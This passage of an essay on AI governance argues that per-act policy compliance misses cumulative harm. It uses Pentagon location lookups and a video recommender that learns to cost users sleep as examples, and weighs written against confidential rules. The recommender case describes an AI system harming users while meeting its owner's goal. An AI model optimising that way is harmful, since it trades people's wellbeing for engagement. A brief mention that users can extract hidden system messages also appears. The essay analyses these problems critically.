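The law can't always settle the dispute either. US law may permit too much in the Pentagon's case, because Congress wrote it before anyone could analyse millions of people's records so cheaply, while Chinese law forbids too much. A product like LuminosAI's, which tests whether a system follows the law, would report success in both cases.

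### Harm to people who never signed

The Americans in those location records have no contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon or any governance vendor. Each lookup might be lawful and fairly harmless, but thousands of them together can show where a person worships, whom they visit and which doctor they see. A check that evaluates each lookup separately will approve them all.

A recommendation system can do similar damage without any government involvement. For example, the owner of a video app might want people to watch for longer but ban violent and fraudulent videos. The system might never recommend a banned video, yet learn that people about to go to bed will often watch one more video. If a user loses 12 minutes of sleep to an extra video every night, the loss comes to 73 hours a year, or 73 million hours across a million users.

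The system has met its owner's goal and broken no rule. In Jha and colleagues' terms, it is reliable but not socially judicious. A policy that denied every act whose harm exceeded *t* would not help much, because a system could still do up to *n* × *t* of harm in *n* permitted acts. With a limit of 15 minutes of lost sleep per recommendation, a user who got one recommendation a night could still lose 91 hours of sleep a year.

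A rule about totals, such as a nightly limit for each user, would work better. The owner could also switch off late-night recommendations for half of a group of volunteers, chosen at random, and compare how the two halves sleep. So policy compliance can cover harm that builds up, provided somebody measures the total and writes a rule about it. The shop whose agent paid 400 unjustified refunds had a strong reason to do this, because it was losing its own money. But the app's owner earns money from the lost sleep, so the rule probably has to come from outside the company.

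Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script had already been through Chinese censorship. The models' developers may not have written a rule requiring this, so their compliance records wouldn't show a problem. Wang and Göksel expect these effects to spread as developers train new models on text generated by older ones.

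### The case for written rules

The best defence of policy compliance is that people can read a written policy, argue about it and get it changed. The alternative may be values that a developer put into a model without stating them, which are hard to contest. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define "values". The papers mostly relied on people's preferences between answers, and increasingly on other AI models' judgements.

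Smart and colleagues also describe how the European Parliament chose Claude to give people access to its archives, based on Anthropic's claim that its training method makes the model "value-aligned". They say nobody had independently evaluated the claim. A written list of what the archive assistant must and mustn't do would have given members of the Parliament something to debate.

But developers now publish rules too. Anthropic has a constitution, and OpenAI has a Model Spec that, according to an article in Lawfare, pairs each principle with examples of allowed and disallowed answers. Anyone can read and criticise these documents, but only the companies can change them. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) warns that calling such a document a constitution can obscure who has power and who is accountable for using it. The same questions apply to a deployer's policy. A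 compliance officer is accountable to the company's managers, which does little to help a customer whom the policy harms.

The defence is much weaker when the policy is confidential. Choi and colleagues describe a hypothetical carmaker that forbids its chatbot to discuss the laws that protect buyers of defective cars. If the company keeps this rule secret, a customer who is told "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether the chatbot lacks the information or was instructed to withhold it, and so can't object to the policy even though it exists in writing. Wang and Göksel note that most companies don't publish their system messages, though skilled users can often extract them.

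Published rules may also not be the ones that apply. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, points out that Claude's constitution didn't govern military deployments, as Anthropic acknowledged. Contracts set the limits there. The public learned a lot about them because Anthropic went to court, where the parties' emails and the Pentagon's four-page justification became part of the record. Outsiders also filed briefs, which the owner of a defective car couldn't expect in a dispute with the manufacturer. The appeals court's opinion lists 15 supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

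Companies have good reasons to keep some rules private. If the shop announced that its agent pays refunds of up to $100 without asking a manager, it would soon get a lot of claims just under that limit. But the shop could keep the limit private and still disclose that it has a rule about refunds. The carmaker could publish a list of topics its chatbot won't discuss, and let an independent auditor read the full policy, as Ball and Hackemann suggest for developers. The chatbot could also tell the customer that a company rule prevents it from answering, and where to complain about the rule.
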